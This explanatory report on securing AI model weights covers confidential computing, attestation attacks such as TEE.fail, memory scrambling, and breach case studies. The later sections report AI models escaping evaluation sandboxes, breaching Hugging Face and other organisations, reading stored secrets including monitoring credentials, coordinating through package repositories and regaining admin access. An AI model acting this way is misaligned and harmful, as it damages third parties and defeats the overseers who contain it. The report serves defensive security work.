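| Vertex AI model uploads | 5 March 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 41 |
| CodeBuild filters | 25 August 2025 | 27 August 2025 | 2 |

The flaws existed before anyone reported them, so customers were exposed for longer than the table shows. Customers cannot patch a flaw they do not know about, so they have to rely on a second barrier that works even if the first fails.

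### How confidential computing keeps the cloud operator out

In these cases, the vendor wanted to keep intruders out. A developer may also worry about a dishonest vendor engineer or an intruder who has taken over the vendor's own systems.

A cloud provider uses a program called a hypervisor to divide each physical server into virtual machines for its customers. Anyone who controls the hypervisor can normally read the virtual machines' memory, including any weights in it. Larkfield's separate accounts do not prevent this.

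Confidential computing uses the processor to protect a virtual machine from the hypervisor. Suppose a production server at Larkfield needs the key to decrypt a checkpoint. A typical design works like this:

1. **Protected memory.** The processor creates a virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot read.
2. **Measured start-up.** The system calculates a hash of each piece of software before running it and combines the hashes into one measurement.
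3. **A fresh challenge.** The server asks Larkfield's key service for the decryption key. The key service replies with a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
4. **Attestation.** The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and a public key that the server has just created. The chip's manufacturer has certified the signing key, so the key service can check that the report came from a genuine chip.
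5. **A check on the GPU.** The GPU produces its own signed report, and the server sets up an encrypted connection to it.
6. **Key release.** If both reports match software and settings that Larkfield has approved, the key service encrypts the decryption key with the server's public key. Only that server can then use it.

The measurement in the second step builds up one piece at a time:

**Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ))**

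Here cᵢ is the next piece of software, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two strings, and M₀ is a fixed starting value. Changing any piece, or the order in which the pieces start, changes the final measurement M.

The key service therefore checks more than the caller's permissions:

**Release = Allow(use the key) ∧ Genuine(report) ∧ Fresh(report) ∧ Approved(M)**

The first condition is the ordinary access rule for accounts and roles. The other three stop someone who steals the server's cloud credential from simply using it to decrypt the checkpoint on another machine.

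Larkfield has to keep the key service out of the cloud operator's reach. If the same provider runs it without similar protection, a hostile operator might release the key without checking any report. Larkfield could run the key service on its own hardware or with a different provider.

Attestation shows which software is running, not whether that software is safe, so flawed programs and authorised employees remain a risk.

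### What confidential computing leaves exposed

NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs encrypt data travelling between the CPU and the GPU and between protected GPUs, according to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026). But the weights in the GPU's own memory are unencrypted, and only access rules protect them. Encrypting this memory would slow the GPU down too much, because it reads the weights for every piece of output. Someone who can probe the memory directly or bypass the GPU's internal software may be able to read the weights.

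The GPU also depends on other hardware. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks rely on the CPU's protected environment. If an attacker breaks Intel's or AMD's protection, the GPU's may fail too. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, avoids this by letting the accelerator control its own memory and check its own tasks, as the draft SL5 standard requires. A large model may also run across many machines, and one machine without confidential computing is enough to break the protection.

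An attack called *TEE.fail* showed in October 2025 how an intruder could defeat attestation. The attacker needs physical access to the server and places a device between the processor and its memory, according to SecurityWeek. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The device records encrypted data, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same memory location always looks the same. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called Synkhronix used this to recover secret keys from Intel and AMD systems.

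In some cases, researchers extracted the keys that sign attestation reports, even from fully updated machines. Someone with such a key can forge a report for a computer that has no protection, and Larkfield's key service would then send them the decryption key. The researchers showed that stolen keys could also undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation.

Larkfield could reduce this risk by accepting reports only from the chips it rents. A key stolen from any other chip would then be useless, but the provider's staff could still attack a server that Larkfield rents. Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the flaw, according to SC Media, and Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Confidential computing therefore cannot settle the dispute over whether Anthropic's weights are safe from cloud partners' data-centre staff, and locks, cameras and supervision of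 people near the machines remain necessary.

Some attacks need only software. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, which defeated one of the protections in AMD's system in 2023, and a flaw Google found in 2025 in how AMD's processors check updates to their internal code. Attestation can help with such flaws once a fix exists, because a key service can refuse machines without it.

Confidential computing also slows the model down. Jain and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which responses took about 10 to 20 percent longer. They say that most inference runs without this protection, partly because of the delay. They have a reason to stress the slowdown, since their product protects weights in a different way. But even a smaller slowdown would matter to a company with a very large number of GPUs.

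### Scrambling the weights in memory

The alternative, CloakLM, is software that makes a stolen copy of GPU memory harder to use. Common programs for running models keep the weights in large unbroken blocks and read them in a predictable order, so someone who copies the memory can work out where each layer begins and how the weights fit together. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Hermes, that rebuilt a neural network exactly from data sent between the CPU and the GPU.

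CloakLM disrupts this by controlling traffic between the CPU and the GPU to leave less spare capacity for copying data out. It also shuffles the weights between and within layers, and scatters them across the GPU's physical memory. The software that runs the model keeps a map of their locations, so the model still works normally.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on LLaMA and Qwen models and report near-native speed for authorised use. CloakLM works with PyTorch and vLLM, two common programs for running models, and needs no new hardware.

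It protects against fewer attackers than confidential computing does. It can hinder someone who copies memory from outside the serving software, for example by attaching a device to the server. It does not stop someone who controls the server's operating system or hypervisor, or who can read the map, so it offers little protection from a hostile cloud operator.

The weights are also only reordered, not encrypted, and Brown and colleagues partly undid a similar rearrangement, which gives some reason for caution. Jain and colleagues aim to make theft more expensive, not impossible, and designed CloakLM to work alongside confidential computing. Larkfield could use both, since scrambling would make GPU memory harder to exploit if someone got past the hardware's access rules.

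## What breaches across environments have shown

Security researchers stop once they have proved that a flaw works, but real intruders keep going, and the company they broke into has to notice them, shut them out and explain what happened. Four well-documented breaches outside AI tested the kinds of boundary Larkfield relies on. In 2026, AI companies began to report breaches of their own.

### A forgotten test tenant at Microsoft

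Microsoft keeps its corporate email in one tenant (a separate directory of users and programs in its cloud) and runs tests in others. In late November 2023, Russian state hackers guessed the password of an account in an old test tenant. The account did not require a second proof of identity. Microsoft said in January 2024 that the tenant contained an old test application with elevated access to the corporate environment. The hackers used that application to read the email of senior leaders, security staff and legal staff.

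Microsoft noticed the break-in on 12 January, about seven weeks after it happened. In March it said that the hackers had used information from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems.

The company promised to apply its current security standards to old systems, even where this disrupted its business. By September 2024 it had removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants, which gives an idea of how many forgotten connections a large company can collect. At Larkfield, a forgotten connection would be an old role in the weight store that still trusts an identity in the sandbox account.

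### From development to backups at LastPass

LastPass, which makes a password manager, kept customers' data out of its development environment. In August 2022, an intruder took over a software engineer's laptop, got into that environment and stole source code, technical documents and some internal secrets. LastPass ended the intrusion after four days, rebuilt the environment and declared the incident closed.

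The intruder then used the stolen information to target one of the only four engineers with access to the keys for the company's cloud backups, and infected that engineer's home computer. With the engineer's master password, the intruder opened a company vault containing the keys and copied backups of customers' data, including their encrypted passwords. According to LastPass's March 2023 account, the activity continued until 26 October 2022. Much of it looked normal because the intruder had valid credentials, but AWS alerts about unusual attempts to use roles helped reveal it.

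LastPass replaced the credentials and tightened the rules on its storage. Restricting access to four people had made the intruder's work harder but had also made them obvious targets. Accepting backup requests only from managed company machines might have stopped the theft even after the keys were stolen.

### A stolen key and a doubtful explanation

Microsoft kept the keys that sign users' login tokens in an isolated production network. In May 2023, Chinese hackers began using one of these keys, created in 2016 for consumer accounts, to forge tokens. A flaw in Microsoft's checks let the forged tokens open company and government mailboxes too. The hackers read email from 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The US State Department noticed the intrusion in its own logs about a month after it began and told Microsoft.

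In September 2023, Microsoft described how the hackers had most probably obtained the key. It said a signing system had crashed in 2021 and the saved copy of its memory had accidentally included the key. Engineers had then moved that copy to a debugging environment on the corporate network, where the hackers could have found it through an engineer's compromised account. Microsoft no longer had the logs to prove this.

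The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, investigated and concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that its public explanation was inaccurate, because it had never found a memory copy containing the key, but it did not correct that explanation publicly until March 2024, after repeated questions.

Microsoft cancelled the key and later moved the service that signs consumer tokens into confidential virtual machines. These changes protect new keys, but nobody can be sure they closed the route the hackers used. The discarded explanation is still a useful warning for Larkfield, because a memory copy from a machine running the frontier model would contain weights. Engineers should keep such copies in the training account and guard them like checkpoints.

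### A compromised build step

Build pipelines on GitHub often include steps that strangers wrote and share for free. In March 2025, an attacker obtained a credential that could be used to change one of these steps, `tj-actions/changed-files`, which more than 23,000 repositories used. The attacker redirected the step's existing version labels to malicious code, so pipelines that used those labels ran it. The code copied secrets from the build machines into build logs, which anyone can read when a project is public.

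A security company reported the breach within a day, and GitHub temporarily removed the step. Affected projects then had to replace their exposed secrets. The lasting fix is to request outside code by its hash, because nobody can point a hash at different code. Larkfield already identifies checkpoints by hash and should do the same for every tool in its build account.

### OpenAI's models in July 2026

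OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities in sandboxes it meant to isolate from the internet and from its other internal systems. The models got out through shared internal infrastructure and reached outside systems, including Hugging Face's.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster within OpenAI and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says customer data and products were unaffected.

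OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats these as warnings that OpenAI failed to act on, and the company has conceded that some could have led to an earlier response.

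On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of a service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. They took the service offline, rebuilt it, blocked the known flaws and allowed hacking evaluations to resume two days later. The models regained internet access less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, because it had another, unknown flaw.

The alert that finally led to containment arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, and the models read the stored secrets in between. Those five and a half hours would have been long enough to send out an uncompressed 2-terabyte model at 1 gigabit a second.

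*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) claims that OpenAI's current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That estimate may overstate the system's performance, since OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this behaviour. Even a perfect alert would have helped only if someone had been willing to stop the run, and nobody stopped it on 27 June.

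### Closing the routes out

On 20 July, OpenAI sharply restricted outbound traffic, at first blocking all of it from workloads in the affected research environment. It also deleted private links to a service that fetched web pages and blocked the creation of new entry points from the internet. Responders did not yet know every route the models had found. A complete block closes unknown routes too, as long as the intruder cannot change the network rules, but it also stops legitimate work.

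OpenAI required all workloads in that environment to run in small virtual machines. It first blocked access to the package service and then removed the service from the environment. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had patched the service but kept it, so the sandboxes still depended on it having no further flaws. Researchers still need outside software and data, so OpenAI's longer-term plan allows some workloads to use a controlled cache.

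To clear away what the models had left behind, responders also shut down six groups of containers the models had created, disabled 311 package repositories they had used to exchange messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI then began rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage from scratch. It had good reason not to rely on a clean-up alone, because a different internal model had already used key material left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator access.

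Hugging Face intended the machines that process users' datasets to be separate from its wider production systems, but credentials reachable from those machines let the intruders get further in. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. It closed the flaws, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials. The intruders had done most of their work over a weekend, and the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

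Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Larkfield could prepare for this by testing an analysis model in its logs account before it needs one.

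### Whether OpenAI's weights were exposed

OpenAI's technical report does not say whether the models could read any model weights or copied any. The absence of harm to customer data and products does not settle the question, since copying weights need not affect either.

A cluster administrator can generally reach anything the cluster's machines and credentials can. It therefore matters a lot whether any of the 956 secrets gave access to a checkpoint store, but OpenAI describes only some of the secrets.

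OpenAI announced on 28 July that it had deactivated the research model mainly responsible for the attack, encrypted it and restricted it from research access. The model was dangerous to run, and these steps fit the aim of preventing anyone from running it, so they are not evidence that its weights were stolen.

Outside reviewers have not settled the matter in public. CrowdStrike's work for OpenAI supported the lawyers handling the response, and OpenAI published its own report, not CrowdStrike's. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying why the models attacked Hugging Face, and give an independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Their investigation did not cover the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's plans for repairing it.

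### Handling checkpoints in an emergency

By 23 July, four days after the alert, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads using the family of research models involved and locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped training and inference for the main model and for others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint, which had received little traffic, from the same family.

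OpenAI also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began rekeying them. Rekeying usually means encrypting files under a new key, so a stolen old key cannot open the new copies. OpenAI does not describe its method or say when it finished.

Larkfield could turn these measures into a procedure:

1. **Stop new reads.** Administrators block every role that can read or decrypt the affected checkpoints and end the sessions already in use.
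2. **Stop the machines.** A server that has already loaded the weights keeps them in memory after losing its permissions.
3. **Find every copy.** The registry lists the official checkpoints, including compressed and fine-tuned versions. Staff also search storage for copies that nobody registered.
4. **Check the files.** The hashes and signatures show whether the intruder altered anything.
5. **Encrypt and move.** A small team encrypts the files under new keys and puts them in an account that none of the compromised identities can enter.
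6. **Remove the originals.** The team first saves the access records, which may be the only way to find out whether someone copied the files.
7. **Restore work gradually.** Each job gets access again only after someone has checked the machines and code it uses.

The fifth step takes more work than Larkfield's normal release process, which re-encrypts only the small data key under a different master key. An intruder who has seen the data key could still decrypt the files after that, so Larkfield has to generate a new data key and encrypt the whole checkpoint again.

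Moving a hundred 2-terabyte checkpoints at 10 gigabits a second would take about 44 hours. The team should move the most capable models first and keep an empty restricted account ready. A mass transfer also looks like a theft, so security staff need a list of expected transfers to compare with actual traffic.

None of this affects a copy that an intruder has already taken. If the intruder also has the old key, re-encrypting the files protects only the company's copies.

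### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems in six of those runs.

The evaluations took place in an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Anthropic believed the environment was cut off from the internet and told Claude so, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Claude could therefore reach the internet through an ordinary connection, whereas OpenAI's models had needed a previously unknown flaw to do so.

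Claude affected three organisations. The most serious case exposed credentials and several hundred rows from a production database. In another, Claude published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not find them until 24 July. The two victims it had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing. Anthropic had stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on its suppliers.

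Anthropic says these evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. If so, the company's weights were safer than if the tests had run beside its research systems. But the incidents do not show how well that separation would resist an attack, because Claude was looking for targets elsewhere.

A simple test before each evaluation could have found the open connection. In such a test, a program in the sandbox tries to reach an outside address, and the evaluation starts only if the attempt fails. Anthropic likewise says that checking all internet access paths beforehand would have helped reveal the problem.

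According to The Record, Irregular argued in its post *Addressing Recent Incidents* that existing monitoring tools are badly suited to evaluation logs because they flag offensive behaviour and could produce many false alarms. That is a real difficulty when the test asks a model to attack something. It matters less for network traffic, because a sealed environment should have no outside connections, so a single one is enough to justify an alarm. Zack Korman, a security executive quoted by The Record, called the post "full of excuses".

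Anthropic later extended its search and raised the count to four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. All four happened in evaluations built by the same partner.

### Access to Mythos through a contractor

Outsiders can also reach a restricted model through an approved partner. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. Within days, members of a private online group had reportedly begun using it (eWeek, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*).

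People allegedly gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, reportedly without needing a software flaw. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* describes them combining access linked to a contractor's worker with informed guesses. An Anthropic spokesperson said the breach was contained in the contractor's environment and affected no Anthropic systems, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*.

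These reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights. If the reports are right, the controls protecting the weights held, but those limiting who could use the model failed. A company can end this kind of access by cancelling credentials, which would not work against someone with a stolen copy of the weights. The group could still have used the model to look for flaws in other systems, possibly including those that guard weights.

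The evidence for this case consists of press reports and short statements. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access, so outsiders may have found the problem before the company did.

### The cases compared

| Case | Intended separation | What connected the two sides | Damage | Time to detection | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email, 2023–24 | Test tenant from corporate email | Old test application with broad access | Leaders' emails; some source code | About seven weeks | Removal of unused applications and tenants |
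| LastPass, 2022 | Development from customer backups | Stolen information, then an engineer's home computer | Customer backups | Four days for the first intrusion; over two months until the second ended | New credentials; stricter storage rules |
| Microsoft signing key, 2023 | Signing keys from other networks | Unknown | Email from 22 organisations | About a month after first known use | Key cancelled; signing moved to protected machines |
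| GitHub build step, 2025 | Build secrets from outside code | Movable version labels | Secrets in build logs | Within a day | New secrets; code requested by hash |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Sandboxes from the internet and internal systems | Shared internal infrastructure | Hugging Face breached; 956 internal secrets read | Partly noticed in May; full response from 19 July | Outbound traffic denied; small virtual machines; shared service removed |
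| Hugging Face, 2026 | Dataset processing from other production systems | Credentials within reach of the processing machines | Internal data and credentials | Within about five days | Flaws closed; machines rebuilt; credentials replaced |
| Anthropic evaluations, 2026 | Test environment from the internet | Connection left open at a partner | Three organisations breached | Three to four months for the earliest | Evaluations stopped; stricter checks on partners |
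| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Approved users from everyone else | A contractor's access | Unauthorised use of the model | Not published | Contained at the contractor |

Several of these connections began as conveniences. Engineers need test applications, backup keys and package services, and each one looks harmless compared with the systems it serves. Larkfield would do well to look first for connections that no longer have an owner, since nobody will complain when it removes them.

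Outsiders often noticed breaches before the company responsible did. The State Department discovered the misuse of Microsoft's key, and OpenAI linked the attack to its own models only after Hugging Face had announced it. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure. A developer that relies only on its own alarms may therefore not learn of a breach for a long time. It can also search old logs whenever another company reports a new kind of failure.

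LastPass and OpenAI each repaired the system where they found the intruder and thought they had dealt with the problem. But the intruder had already learned something useful elsewhere, and the problem was still growing. Before reopening a system, Larkfield should list every secret and document the intruder could have read and assume the intruder will use all of them.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's incident partly supports this view, since its models found flaws that its security team did not know about. But the company also left a compromised service in use and let a suspicious evaluation continue, so this one incident cannot show how the same models would have done against a network without those weaknesses.

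### What case reports cannot show

Thousands of companies may have test environments that intruders entered but could not get beyond, but such cases rarely make the news and the companies have little reason to publish them. The table therefore cannot show how often separate accounts or small virtual machines contain an intruder. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly says that the first OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures do not establish an industry pattern.

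The number of reports also depends on how well a company looks and how much it publishes. If a company suffers B breaches, detects a share d of them and publishes a share q of those it detects, the expected number of public reports is:

**Reports = B × d × q**

Suppose two developers each suffer ten breaches. The first detects eight and publishes them all, while the second detects two and publishes one. Judging by published breaches, the second looks eight times safer, although both had the same number.

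Anthropic's review is unusual in reporting the total number of runs as well as the number of failures. The failures were six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That rate depended on which environments had open connections and on Claude's tasks in the tests, so it is not a general escape rate. A search of transcripts can also miss failures.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. The list mixes breaches with other misbehaviour, so it cannot be used to calculate a breach rate. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

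Even a careful report reflects what its writers could see and were willing to publish. A Hugging Face blog post about the incident mentioned a package service without naming the product, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, and OpenAI supplied the name. Wijk and colleagues relied on records that OpenAI gave them, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

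Undetected theft leaves no report at all. When a company says it has found no evidence that anyone copied its weights, the value of that statement depends on its logs. If p is the chance of a theft before anyone checks, and v is the chance that the logs would reveal one, the chance of a theft after a search finds nothing is:

**P(theft | nothing found) = p(1 − v) / (1 − pv)**

If p is 10 percent, finding no sign of theft in logs that would reveal nine thefts in ten lowers the chance of a theft to about 1 percent. If the logs would reveal only two in ten, the chance is still about 8 percent. Microsoft's investigators were in the weaker position because they lacked records. Larkfield should log every checkpoint read and keep the logs for years, because it may learn of a theft long after the files were taken.
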